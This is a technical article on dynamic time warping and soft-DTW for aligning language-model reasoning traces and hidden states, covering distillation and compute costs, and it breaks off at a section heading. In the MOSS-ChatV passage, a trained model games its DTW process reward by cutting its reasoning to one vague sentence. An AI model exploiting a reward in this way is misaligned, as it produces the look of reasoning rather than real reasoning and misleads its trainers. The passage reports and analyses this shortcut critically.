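| | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The correct matching needs the zeros in rows B and C. No warping path can contain both, whatever the distances, window or penalties, because moving from either one to the other means going back in one of the sequences. The lowest possible cost is 2, and 5 of the 13 paths reach it. A response with steps A-D-E, which shares only the first step, also has a cost of 2. DTW therefore can't distinguish a harmless change of order from a different solution.

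### Free ends

Open-end DTW drops the requirement that the last elements of both sequences align. It compares all of X with every prefix of Y (the first element, the first two, and so on) and keeps the prefix that fits best. This is useful when a token limit cut X short, or when Y contains further checks after the answer.

Giorgino (2009) notes in *Computing and Visualizing Dynamic Time Warping Alignments in R* that prefixes of different lengths can be compared only by average distance, not total distance.

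The length of the best prefix also estimates what fraction of the full sequence a truncated one had completed. In *Matching incomplete time series with dynamic time warping*, Giorgino (2009) tested this on stroke rehabilitation recordings and other datasets, and the root-mean-square error was below 10%.

Subsequence DTW frees both ends of the longer sequence and finds the unbroken stretch of Y that best matches all of X. AudioLabs' *Subsequence DTW* describes two changes to the ordinary procedure. The first row of accumulated costs is no longer a running total. Instead,

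D(1, *j*) = C(1, *j*)

so a path can start at any element of Y without paying for the elements before it. The final cost is the smallest value in the last row, wherever it occurs, so the path can also end anywhere. Backtracking starts from that value and stops when it reaches the first row.

In AudioLabs' example, X is (3, 0, 6) and Y is (2, 4, 0, 4, 0, 0, 5, 2). The accumulated costs are:

| | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
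|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | **1** | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 | **1** | **1** | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 | **2** | 6 |

The smallest value in the last row is 2, and the path in bold matches X to the stretch (4, 0, 0, 5). Ordinary DTW would give 11 for the same two sequences.

AudioLabs warns that all of X may match a single element of Y. A generic token makes this more likely, since the path no longer has to run between opposite corners of the table and can stay on that token. In the six-to-three example, freeing the ends of the three-token response would let all six tokens of the other response match the generic one, for a total of 6 instead of 10.

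Free ends also help little with a detour in the middle. When A-B-C is aligned with A-B-D-D-D-C, matching through the detour adds 3 to the total distance, while ending the match early and pairing C with a wrong step adds only 1. Subsequence DTW chooses the early ending, which lowers the total but matches the last step incorrectly.

### DTW as a training reward

Tao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MOSS-ChatV*, compared ordinary and subsequence DTW as rewards for reasoning about videos. Both rewards measure how well the model's reasoning text matches reference text, so the results do not concern hidden states.

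Their task was to predict what an object in a video would do next. The training set had 11,654 questions about 1,218 videos, each with a reference reasoning trace. They split both traces into short text steps and set the local distance to 1 minus the average of three ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and phrases two texts share. For each question, the model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) wrote several responses, and training made the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reward had one part for a correct answer, one for the right format, and a process reward of

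exp(−*α* × DTW cost)

where *α* sets how quickly the reward falls as the cost rises.

With ordinary DTW, the model cut its reasoning down to a single sentence saying that the answer was based on the video content. With subsequence DTW, response lengths fluctuated at first and then stabilized. Without any process reward, they stayed unstable.

Tao and colleagues' explanation, that very short reasoning minimises the ordinary DTW cost, is only partly convincing. Every generated step beyond the length of the reference adds a pair, so the reward favours cutting a long trace. But a single sentence must still match every reference step, so making the trace shorter than the reference does not reduce the number of pairs. The collapse to one sentence may have been a shortcut found during training rather than the best-scoring response. Their subsequence version also let the alignment skip steps inside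 either sequence without penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of free ends.

The table shows accuracy in percent on their own test set and on two general video benchmarks.

| Training | MOSS-Video | MVBench | VideoMME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 67.1 | 59.7 |
| Imitating the reference traces | 71.4 | 65.1 | 55.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, no process reward | 84.2 | 65.2 | 55.3 |
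| Reinforcement learning, subsequence DTW reward | 86.6 | 67.6 | 60.0 |

(The abstract gives 87.2% for the last model on MOSS-Video.) Most of the gain on MOSS-Video came from reinforcement learning itself, and the alignment reward added 2.4 points. The reward helped more clearly on the general benchmarks, where it reversed the losses caused by the other kinds of training. There are no accuracy figures for ordinary DTW, so the argument against it is based on response length.

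Tao and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the reasoning. With the alignment reward, the reasoning agreed with the final answer more often (0.79 against 0.72), but it was more repetitive and scored slightly lower for coherence and relevance.

### Dropping tokens at a price

If one response has a detour in the middle, the alignment needs to leave tokens out. Minimal variance matching, which Giorgino also describes, matches each element of the shorter sequence to exactly one element of the longer sequence and skips the rest without penalty. For the two responses to 17 × 24, it would match 40 of the longer response's 100 tokens and skip the other 60. Because skipping has no penalty, it can use whichever 40 tokens make the responses look most alike.

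Dvornik, Hadji and colleagues (2021), in *Drop-DTW*, charge for each omission. Let *i* count the tokens of the short response and *j* those of the long one, and let *d* be the price of dropping a long token. M(*i*, *j*) is the lowest cost when the path matches token *j* to token *i*, and D(*i*, *j*) is the lowest cost when it may also drop token *j*:

M(*i*, *j*) = C(*i*, *j*) + min( D(*i*−1, *j*−1), D(*i*, *j*−1), M(*i*−1, *j*) )

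D(*i*, *j*) = min( M(*i*, *j*), D(*i*, *j*−1) + *d* )

The last term in the first line uses M because the path can match token *j* to a second token in the other response only if it has not dropped *j*. A more general version can drop tokens from both responses.

With a penalty *d* of 0.4 per dropped token, the path drops the three-token detour for a total of 1.2 instead of matching it for a total of 3. When tokens can be dropped from both responses, an isolated pair is kept only if its distance is below 2*d*, the penalty for dropping both tokens. An extra token in a many-to-one match is kept only if its distance is below *d*. The penalty therefore has to be larger than the distances between tokens that truly correspond and smaller than those between unrelated tokens. If all the distances are between 88 and 93, as they would be for random points in 4,096 dimensions, the range of suitable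 penalties is very narrow.

Dvornik and colleagues set the penalty for dropping an element at a percentile of the values in the cost matrix, such as the 30th for instructional videos. In the 17 × 24 example, pairs of tokens from the same step fill 19% of the matrix, so the 30th percentile would be a plausible choice if those pairs had the smallest distances. But with 50 steps of equal length, same-step pairs fill only 2%, and a penalty at the 30th percentile would exceed the distances of many false matches. Long reasoning traces therefore need a much lower percentile than short responses.

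Dvornik and colleagues tested several methods on videos of people carrying out tasks such as cooking, where much of the footage belongs to no step. Each method aligned embeddings of video clips with embeddings of written instructions. The results on the CrossTask dataset, in percent, were:

| Method | What it can leave out | Frames labelled correctly | Overlap with true steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTW | Nothing | 11.2 | 10.1 |
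| OTAM | The start and end | 19.5 | 11.6 |
| Needleman–Wunsch | Anything, but matches are one-to-one | 68.8 | 9.5 |
| Dropping first, then DTW | Anything | 60.1 | 13.8 |
| Drop-DTW | Anything | 70.2 | 30.5 |

Overlap is the better measure because the first score also counts frames outside every step, so a method can do well by leaving most of the video unmatched. Needleman–Wunsch, an algorithm from biology that aligns whole sequences with gaps, can match only one clip to each instruction, which explains its low overlap. Dropping clips before alignment did much worse than dropping and aligning them together, because the alignment can't undo an early mistake. This is a reason not to delete apparent detours from a response before running DTW.

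Drop-DTW still requires matches to stay in order, as Dvornik and colleagues acknowledge. It aligns A-B-C with A-C-B by matching A and one of the other steps, then dropping the remaining step from both responses. The output looks as if each response had a step the other lacked.

### Local alignment

Two responses may share only a passage in the middle, with different openings and endings. If the alignment can start and end anywhere in both sequences, minimizing total distance fails because an empty match has a total of zero. AudioLabs' *Common Subsequence Matching* instead gives similar elements positive scores and dissimilar ones negative scores, then finds the path with the highest total score.

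The Smith–Waterman algorithm, which comes from molecular biology, does this with a penalty *γ* for each element it skips:

H(*i*, *j*) = max( 0, H(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *s*(*i*, *j*), H(*i*−1, *j*) − *γ*, H(*i*, *j*−1) − *γ* )

Here *s*(*i*, *j*) is the score for matching element *i* with element *j*. The zero lets an alignment start over wherever the total would otherwise be negative. Backtracking starts at the largest value in the table and stops at a zero.

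The next table shows four methods applied to the short response A-B-C. Steps can be dropped from either response, and each drop has a cost of 0.4. For Smith–Waterman, a true match scores 1, a false match scores −1, and *γ* is 0.4. Higher scores and lower costs mean better matches.

| Other response | DTW cost | Subsequence DTW cost | Drop-DTW cost | Smith–Waterman score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C-D-D (check at the end) | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 3 |
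| A-B-D-D-D-C (detour) | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| A-C-B (reordered) | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| A-D-E (mostly different) | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |

Ordinary DTW gives the detour a larger distance than the mostly different response, while the other three methods rank the mostly different response last. In the detour, Smith–Waterman keeps only A and B, because skipping three tokens subtracts 1.2 from the score and matching C adds only 1. If the penalty per skipped token, *γ*, were below one third, it would skip the three tokens and match C too.

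Cosine similarities between hidden states can serve as local alignment scores only after a threshold is subtracted from them. Random pairs of tokens in the final layer of GPT-2 have a similarity of 0.885, so without a threshold, nearly every match would add to the total and the alignment would spread across both responses.

Tan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Reasoning*, used Smith–Waterman to compare reasoning traces with expert solutions. They collected traces from eight models on 180 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. They split the traces and solutions into steps, turned each step into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, and aligned the vectors. They then computed the average cosine similarity of the matched steps, which they treated as a measure of reasoning quality, and the share of expert steps that were matched.

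They then tried to predict the alignment score from the shape of the trace. Features describing how its steps cluster and form loops explained 23.6% of the variance on average, compared with 6.4% for simpler graph features. After correction for the number of features, the figures were 11.2% and 3.2%. These features and the alignment score come from the same embeddings, so part of the relation may reflect the embedding model rather than the reasoning. The alignment score also averages over matched steps only, so a trace can score well even if only a few of its steps match closely.

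It is also unclear whether the alignment was local. The pseudocode in the appendix has no zero in the recurrence and backtracks from the final corner, which makes it a global alignment with gaps. It also uses raw cosine similarity as the match score. Anyone reusing the method would need to check the code before calling the result Smith–Waterman.

Allowing an alignment to skip steps makes any two responses look more alike. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) compared generated answers with correct ones, first position by position and then after Needleman–Wunsch alignment. Alignment consistently raised measured precision, especially on first-order logic. The main analysis kept the position-by-position comparison, because alignment maximises overlap by design and can hide a failure to keep the required structure. For hidden states, a baseline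 from unrelated responses should use the same free ends, drop penalty or gap penalty as the real comparison.

### Matching steps instead of tokens

Matching whole steps lets an alignment skip a step in a single decision, whether the step has 5 tokens or 500, but the alignment method must still allow gaps. *FinChain* (2025), a benchmark of financial reasoning, aligns a model's steps with reference steps by ordinary DTW, which has no gaps, and counts two steps as consistent only if both their meaning and their results agree. Its score is 1 − (cost / path length). A solution with all four reference steps and two extra checks would score 1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.67, even if every step were correct.

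Ordinary DTW can still locate a lasting disagreement between two traces. *Adaptive Semantic Branching* (2026) aligns text embeddings of their steps and gives each of the *m* steps in one trace its highest similarity to any of its partners. It then looks for the split after step *k* that maximises

J(*k*) = (√(*k*(*m* − *k*)) / *m*) × (average similarity before the split − average similarity after it)

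For similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the best split comes after step 5, where J is 0.19. A split before the isolated dip at step 3 gives a J of only 0.14, so a brief detour does not count as the point where the traces diverge.

All of this requires deciding where steps begin and end. Cutting the text at sentences or line breaks is easy, but the hidden states may not change sharply there. *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete* (Gupta and Kumar) tested this on 997 mathematics traces, using layer 16 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It fitted a switching linear dynamical system, a model in which the hidden state follows one of several simple rules of movement and sometimes switches to another. If reasoning had distinct phases, the switches should have lined up with them, but the agreement was at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The inferred states instead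 tracked position in the trace and type of token.

The hidden states shifted detectably, but only slightly, at phase boundaries. The directions that distinguished phases were unrelated to the directions of greatest variance, so keeping only the leading principal components may discard the information that separates one step from the next, even though it helps when distances are bunched together.

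Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, and their models included the same distilled Llama. They took one hidden state per sentence, passed it through a learned encoder, and then fitted a similar switching model. A model with a handful of regimes predicted the next state better than one with a single rule, and the regimes corresponded to stages of reasoning. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also found signs of separate regimes at the sentence level.

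The encoder was trained to place neighbouring sentences close together, and this training alone could create persistent regimes. Harrasse and colleagues checked this by training it on non-adjacent sentences, and the differences between reasoning models and base models remained. Shuffling the sentences removed the gain in prediction, but shuffling also removes the progress signal, as scrambling tokens does, so the regimes may mark only early, middle and late parts.

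Even if the regimes are real, each lasts too long to count as a single step. In the distilled Llama, the chance of staying in the same regime from one sentence to the next was 0.82, which implies an average run of five or six sentences. The short response to 17 × 24 would fit entirely within one such run.

DTW on tokens works with continuous hidden states because it needs no boundaries between steps. But the continuity makes it harder to tell where a detour starts and ends, so the exact tokens that Drop-DTW leaves out deserve little weight. For matching steps, it is safer to split the text into steps than to look for jumps in the hidden states, and to repeat the alignment with a different split. A step that goes unmatched under only one split may be unmatched only because of where the text was divided.

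## What does soft-DTW add, and does it help train language models?

A DTW cost can also serve as a loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Training usually uses gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each model parameter would affect the loss (the loss's derivatives), then adjusts the parameters to lower it. Tao and colleagues did not need the DTW cost's derivatives because they used the cost only as a reward for finished responses. Training a model to bring its hidden states closer to another's does require them, and ordinary DTW gives poor ones.

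Ordinary DTW returns the sum of local distances along the single best path, so the derivative of that sum is 1 for each cell on the path and 0 for every other cell. Suppose the best path has a sum of 10.00 and a quite different one has a sum of 10.01. Training acts only on the matches in the first path. If an update raises that path's sum to 10.02, the second path becomes the best and the next update acts on different matches, although the sum DTW returns has hardly changed. Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, expected such jumps to hamper gradient descent. Training can also reinforce a bad path, because it draws the matched states together and lowers that path's sum further.

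### Averaging over every path

Cuturi and Blondel replaced the minimum with a soft minimum:

min_γ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) = −γ log Σ exp(−*a*ᵢ/γ)

The positive number γ sets the amount of smoothing. As γ approaches 0, the soft minimum approaches the ordinary minimum. With more than one cost, the soft minimum is always below the ordinary one, and it is further below when several costs are close to the smallest. For example, with γ = 1, three costs of 1 have a soft minimum of 1 − ln 3, or about −0.10.

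The recurrence changes in one place. If R(*i*, *j*) is the smoothed accumulated cost, then

R(*i*, *j*) = C(*i*, *j*) + min_γ( R(*i*−1, *j*), R(*i*, *j*−1), R(*i*−1, *j*−1) )

The value in the last corner is the soft minimum of the costs of all the paths, even though each step looks at only three neighbours. To see why, let Z = exp(−R/γ). The recurrence then becomes

Z(*i*, *j*) = exp(−C(*i*, *j*)/γ) × ( Z(*i*−1, *j*) + Z(*i*, *j*−1) + Z(*i*−1, *j*−1) )

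Soft-DTW adds up the paths into each cell, weighting each path by exp(−cost/γ). Every path contributes, but paths with lower costs have larger weights.

For the sequences (1, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 4, 4), ordinary DTW gives 1, while soft-DTW with γ = 1 gives −0.39, and the best of the 25 paths has a quarter of the total weight. With γ = 0.1, soft-DTW gives 1.00 to two decimals, and the best path has over 99.9% of the weight.

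The derivative of soft-DTW with respect to a cell of the cost matrix is the share of the total weight that belongs to paths through that cell. For the same example with γ = 1, these shares are:

| | *y*₁ = 1 | *y*₂ = 2 | *y*₃ = 4 | *y*₄ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ = 1 | **1.00** | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| *x*₂ = 3 | 0.08 | **0.75** | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| *x*₃ = 4 | 0.00 | 0.06 | **0.67** | **1.00** |

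The derivative of ordinary DTW would be 1 in the four bold cells and 0 elsewhere. With soft-DTW, the match between *x*₂ and *y*₃ also influences training, with a weight of 0.56. If one path replaces another as the path with the smallest total distance, their weights change gradually, so the gradient doesn't jump.

Call the shares E(*i*, *j*). When the local distance is squared Euclidean, the gradient for row *i* of X is

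2 Σⱼ E(*i*, *j*)(*x*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ)

Gradient descent moves the row towards a weighted average of the rows it might match. Cuturi and Blondel compute all the shares in one backward pass through the table, which takes about as many operations as the forward pass but requires keeping the whole table in memory.

### A sequence need not be nearest to itself

Because each row moves towards an average, soft-DTW favours flattened copies of a sequence over exact ones. For example, with squared differences and γ = 1, comparing Y = (0, 1) with itself gives −0.55, but comparing it with (0.2, 0.8) gives −0.64. A model trained to reproduce Y with this loss would therefore get a lower loss by outputting (0.2, 0.8) than by outputting Y.

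Blondel, Mensch and Vert (2020) proved in *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series* that, for every positive γ, soft-DTW with squared Euclidean distance is not at its minimum when the two sequences are equal. According to *Soft-MSM* (2026), a paper on another smoothed alignment distance, such flaws make soft-DTW harder to interpret as a measure of dissimilarity.

Blondel and colleagues correct the bias by subtracting the cost of comparing each sequence with itself. Writing *s*(X, Y) for the soft-DTW value, their divergence is

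*s*(X, Y) − ½*s*(X, X) − ½*s*(Y, Y)

This is always zero when X and Y are equal. For (0.2, 0.8) and (0, 1) it is 0.07, so the exact copy now has the lower value.

They proved that the divergence is never negative, and is zero only for equal sequences, when the local distance is either the absolute difference between single numbers or a modified squared distance, *δ* + log(2 − exp(−*δ*)), where *δ* is half the squared Euclidean distance. For ordinary squared Euclidean distance, they had strong numerical evidence but no proof. Neither proof covers cosine distance.

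The correction improved nearest-neighbour classification. In tests on 84 standard datasets, a classifier using the divergence reached at least 99% of the accuracy of one using plain soft-DTW on 87% of the datasets. The plain soft-DTW classifier reached at least 99% of the divergence classifier's accuracy on 53%. The tests used ordinary time series and squared Euclidean distance.

The divergence can still be large for two sequences whose ordinary DTW cost is 0. If one sequence repeats a hidden state 40 times and another repeats the same state 100 times, the divergence is about 19γ. All the local distances are zero, so the divergence depends only on γ and the number of alignment paths in each table. It is positive because the 40-by-100 table has fewer paths than the geometric mean of the counts for the 40-by-40 and 100-by-100 self-comparisons. This penalty on unequal lengths can be useful in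 a training loss, but it can mislead anyone using the divergence to compare responses of different lengths.

### Choosing γ

The amount of smoothing depends on the size of γ relative to the local distances, because multiplying γ and all the distances by the same number leaves the path weights unchanged. A γ of 1 smooths very little when unrelated hidden states are 90 apart, but it smooths heavily with cosine distances, which are far smaller.

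Soft-DTW also depends on the number of paths. The 40-token and 100-token responses to 17 × 24 have more than 10⁴³ paths between them, so soft-DTW can be lower than the ordinary cost by as much as about 100γ. If the ordinary cost is 20, a γ of 1 could in principle bring the result down to −80. Mediocre paths may then hold most of the weight because there are so many of them. A researcher can check for this by looking at how widely the shares E spread around the best path.

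Cuturi and Blondel tested several values of soft-DTW's smoothing parameter by averaging sequences. For each of 79 datasets, they picked ten sequences and searched for an average sequence with the lowest total DTW cost to all ten, after adjusting for length. They compared the result with that of DBA, an established method for averaging under ordinary DTW. The table gives the share of datasets on which soft-DTW's average had a lower ordinary DTW cost than DBA's.

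| γ | Random start | Start from the plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.001 | 97% | 90% |

A little smoothing therefore helped even when the aim was a low ordinary DTW cost, but too much smoothing changed the objective. A lower DTW cost also did not always mean a better average. On heartbeat recordings, a γ of 0.01 produced an average with a kink that none of the originals had, while a γ of 1 followed their shape closely. At the other extreme, Blondel and colleagues found that giving every path equal weight classified sequences worse than plain Euclidean distance did.

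Another of Cuturi and Blondel's experiments raises a doubt about using soft-DTW on language models. They trained small networks to predict the last 40% of a sequence from the first 60%. On new sequences, networks trained with soft-DTW and a small γ had lower DTW loss but higher Euclidean error than networks trained with Euclidean distance. A warping loss penalizes a sharp change only lightly for coming slightly too early or too late. A language model has to predict the next token at each position, so a hidden state with the right content one token late may be of little use.

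### Training a small model to follow a large one

*DWA-KD* (Vu, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applies soft-DTW directly to hidden states in knowledge distillation, which trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. The two models in each pair have different tokenizers, so they split the same text into token sequences of different lengths. During training, both models process the same 11,435 human-written instructions and answers, so soft-DTW aligns their hidden states for the same text rather than for separately generated responses.

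The method builds on dual-space knowledge distillation, which converts each model's final hidden states into the other's space and trains the student to match the teacher's word probabilities. Vu and colleagues added token weights, which focus training on tokens where the student is uncertain and the teacher is confident, and a soft-DTW loss, which compares the two models' sequences as wholes.

Vu and colleagues use a learned linear map to bring each teacher vector to the student's width, then use the cosine distance between a student vector and a mapped teacher vector as the local distance. They compute the divergence once for the token embeddings and once for the final hidden states, and add the two. Blondel and colleagues' proofs don't cover cosine distance, so this loss isn't guaranteed to be lowest when the sequences agree.

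The map could also send every teacher state to one vector. If the student's states all took that same value, every local distance would be zero, and so would the divergence for sequences of equal length. The other losses discourage this collapse because the student's states must still predict different words.

#### A band that follows attention

Vu and colleagues also discourage matches far from an expected position. Instead of a hard window they use a soft band, which adds a fixed penalty to cells outside it. Its centre and width vary from token to token and depend on an attention matrix A, learned as part of the existing technique, which records how strongly each student token attends to each teacher token. Each row of A adds up to 1. For student token *i*, with *S* student tokens and *T* teacher tokens, the centre is

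*c*ᵢ = 0.7 Σⱼ *j* A(*i*, *j*) + 0.3 *iT*/*S*

The sum is the average position that the token attends to, and *iT*/*S* is the position that steady progress would give. The half-width is

*w*ᵢ = 5 + 2*H*ᵢ

where *H*ᵢ = −Σⱼ A(*i*, *j*) log A(*i*, *j*) is the entropy of the row, which is zero when all the attention goes to one token and grows as it spreads out. Attention on a single teacher token gives a half-width of 5, while attention split evenly over four gives 7.8. Cells outside the band cost an extra 1.0, which is large for a cosine distance. Vu and colleagues fixed all these settings without tuning them.

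The average position is a poor guide when attention has two peaks. Suppose both sequences have 100 tokens and the number 17 occurs at positions 10 and 90. If student token 10 divides its attention equally between the two, the average position is 50, the centre is 38 and the half-width is 6.4. The band then covers positions 32 to 44 and penalises the correct match at position 10. Splits like this are plausible. *Dual-Space Knowledge Distillation with Key-Query Matching for Large Language Models* (Tsiapali, Do and Knill, 2026) found that the same kind of attention mostly linked tokens covering the same text but was noisy for repeated tokens such as numbers.

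### How much of the gain comes from warping?

Vu and colleagues measured the student's answers with Rouge-L, which scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with a reference answer. The table shows average scores over four test sets, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the two pairs of models on which they tested the method's parts separately.

| Training | Qwen1.5-1.8B to GPT-2 120M | Mistral-7B to TinyLlama-1.1B |
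|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.68 | 23.54 |
| With soft-DTW | 17.30 | 23.71 |
| With soft-DTW and the band | 17.25 | 24.11 |
| With token weights based on uncertainty | 17.23 | 24.28 |
| Full method | 17.68 | 25.06 |

The full method gained 1.00 point in the smaller pair and 1.52 in the larger. Soft-DTW without the band gained 0.62 and 0.17 respectively, so warping alone accounts for about a ninth of the improvement in the larger pair. The token weights, which involve no warping, gained more than four times as much as warping alone in that pair. The band added 0.40 points in the larger pair and made no real difference in the smaller.

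Differences of this size are hard to trust. Each score is an average over five random seeds, but the seeds only changed how the trained model generated its answers, so the averages don't show how much the scores would vary if the model were trained again. The effect also varied between test sets. In the larger pair, soft-DTW alone raised the score on one set of user instructions by 1.16 points and lowered it by 1.02 on a set of 80 harder questions.

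Even the 0.62 points may have little to do with warping. Compared with the baseline, the soft-DTW variant adds a loss that compares embeddings and hidden states, and it uses warping to decide which ones to compare. The ablation can't separate the effects of these two changes because it doesn't test the same loss with a fixed, correct alignment.

The nearest substitute is in Vu and colleagues' appendix. For the smaller pair, they tested the improved baseline from *A Dual-Space Framework for General Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It aligns identical tokens exactly, without warping, and scored 17.78, against 17.68 for the full warping method. A second version of the warping method, apparently built on this improved baseline, scored 17.89, so soft-DTW and token weights together added only about 0.1 points. The improved baseline also starts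 its projections from better values, so exact alignment may not explain all of its gain.

The extra time and memory use were moderate on these short texts. A training step took 0.45 seconds instead of the baseline's 0.35, and peak memory rose from 26.4 to 29.9 gigabytes.

### The text already gives the alignment

When two models read the same text, software can match their tokens by character position instead of inferring which ones correspond, because each token covers a known range of characters. Suppose one tokenizer splits "multiplication" into "multi" and "plication", and another splits it into "multiplic" and "ation". The splits come after 5 and 9 characters, but both tokenizers reach a boundary after 14, so the two pairs of tokens form one matching chunk.

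Tsiapali and colleagues find all such chunks in a single pass. They compare the end positions of the current tokens and move forward in whichever sequence is behind. When the positions agree, they record a chunk and start the next one. For sequences of *S* and *T* tokens, this takes at most about *S* + *T* steps, while DTW fills *S* × *T* cells.

Existing methods use these positions in different ways:

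- *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each chunk. An optional extra loss compares their hidden states at the aligned positions, through a learned projection and without warping. The extra loss was most useful in some cases where teacher and student shared an architecture.
- He, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleOPD*, match only tokens that start and end at the same characters. They would skip both halves of "multiplication" and resume at the next word. Their loss compares token probabilities, not hidden states.

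He, Lei and colleagues show that exact matching works on long text. In training, their student models wrote mathematical proofs of up to 32,000 tokens, and a teacher model with a different tokenizer scored the matched tokens. The score of one student, Intern-S2-Preview, rose from 21.7 to 44.5 on a proof benchmark. The share of matched tokens was high at the start and increased during training. The researchers did not try warping, so the gain shows only that distillation can succeed without it.

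Tsiapali and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They distilled Qwen1.5-1.8B into GPT-2 twice, first using the learned attention to choose which teacher states each student token receives, then using exact alignment by character position. The average Rouge-L score was 18.49 with learned attention and 18.51 with exact alignment, so learning the correspondence brought no advantage. They considered the exact version less practical because it computes the alignment at every training step, but with a fixed set of texts one could compute the alignments once and store them.

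Soft-DTW could still be better for hidden states in principle. Two tokens that end at the same character need not be at the same stage of processing. For example, a large model may represent the rest of a word before a small one does. A flexible alignment could then pair states that are more alike than those at matching positions. Vu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but their design can't confirm it.

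Warping has a clearer purpose when the two sequences have no text in common. In *AP-GRPO*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained speech language models to recover what people with speech impairments had meant to say. Between clearly recognised words, they used soft-DTW to align the sounds expected from a proposed text with phoneme probabilities computed from the recording. On the hardest recordings, the best model's word error rate fell from 0.75 after ordinary fine-tuning to 0.29 with this method. The method also rewarded keeping the recognised words, so the improvement isn't due to soft-DTW alone. The result also doesn't show that smoothing is necessary. The alignment score served as a reward, and reinforcement learning doesn't need the derivative of a reward, so ordinary DTW could have been used instead.

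### A ground truth for aligning hidden states

The exact alignment that makes warping unnecessary in distillation can also be used to test warping. A researcher can give the same text to two models with different tokenizers, run DTW on their hidden states and check the path against the tokens' character positions. A matched pair is correct if both tokens belong to the same chunk. For a wrong pair, the distance between the tokens in characters measures the size of the error.

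Ordinary prose would make this test too easy, because two tokenizers usually produce tokens at similar rates on it, so linear stretching would also score well. Numbers can make the rates differ. Suppose a text starts with 100 word tokens, the same for both models, followed by a 90-digit number that one tokenizer splits into single digits and the other into groups of three. The sequences have 190 and 130 tokens. Linear stretching pairs the last word in the longer sequence with token 68 of the shorter one, but the correct match is token 100. DTW should find the correct match if the hidden states carry enough information about the correspondence.

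With two models, the test needs a map between their spaces, fitted on other texts. A version with one model needs no map. Different token sequences can decode to the same text, as the paper on approximate likelihood matching points out, so a researcher could run a text through the model once with its usual tokens and again with some words cut into smaller ones. The unusual cuts may produce unusual hidden states, so this version is best with only a modest number of such cuts.

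DTW on the token embeddings alone is a necessary comparison, because both sequences contain the same words in the same order. If it does as well as DTW on hidden states, the test shows only that the method can match words. A good score also wouldn't guarantee good alignment between two different responses, where the wording and the earlier text differ. A poor score would be more informative, because a distance that can't align two readings of one text is unlikely to align two separate solutions to a problem.

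## Can it be run on reasoning traces of tens of thousands of tokens?

Aligning a single pair of long traces takes about a second on one GPU. The difficulty is comparing every pair in a collection, for example a collection of 32,768-token traces from a model with 4,096 coordinates per hidden state, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The work consists of storing the hidden states, filling the cost matrix for each pair and running the recurrence.

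At 16 bits per number, one layer's hidden states for a trace of 32,768 tokens, with 4,096 numbers per token, take up 32,768 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or 268 MB. The cost matrix for two traces of this length has 32,768² cells. Each cell compares two vectors, which takes about 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions. The recurrence adds only two comparisons and one addition per cell.

| | One pair | All pairs among 1,000 traces |
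|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, one layer, 16 bits | 537 MB | 268 GB |
| Cells | 1.07 billion | 536 trillion |
| Cost matrices, 32 bits | 4.3 GB | 2.1 million GB |
| Operations to fill the matrices | 8.8 trillion | 4.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Operations for the recurrence | 3.2 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |

Storage for the states grows with the number of traces, but the computation grows with the number of pairs, which for 1,000 traces is 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500. Saving all 32 layers would take 8.6 TB. It is more practical to save one layer, compare the traces, delete the states, and run the model again for the next layer. Running an 8-billion-parameter model over the 1,000 traces takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, about an eighth of what filling the matrices takes.

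### Filling the matrix

A GPU does thousands of calculations at once, so it is fast when the calculations don't depend on each other. No cell of the cost matrix depends on any other cell. Squared Euclidean distance also splits into three parts:

‖*x* − *y*‖² = ‖*x*‖² + ‖*y*‖² − 2 *x*·*y*

The first two parts need to be computed only once per token. The products *x*·*y* for all the cells form a single matrix multiplication, which GPUs do especially well. Cosine distance is simpler, because it equals 1 − *x*·*y* once every row is scaled to length 1. At a sustained 100 trillion operations per second, which data-centre GPUs can exceed at 16-bit precision, one matrix takes 0.09 seconds and all 499,500 take about 12 hours.

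Code that subtracts the vectors before squaring does the same arithmetic but can run out of memory. If it stores all the differences at once, it needs 17.6 TB for 1.07 billion vectors of 4,096 32-bit numbers each.

The formula can lose precision when the hidden states contain massive activations. An activation of 2,500 adds 6.25 million to a squared length. If both tokens have one, the formula subtracts numbers of that size to recover a squared distance of perhaps 1,000. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers in that range are 0.5 apart, but in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, they are 32,768 apart. The states can stay in 16 bits, but the products and sums should be computed in 32, and removing the affected coordinates first is safer.

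### Running the recurrence

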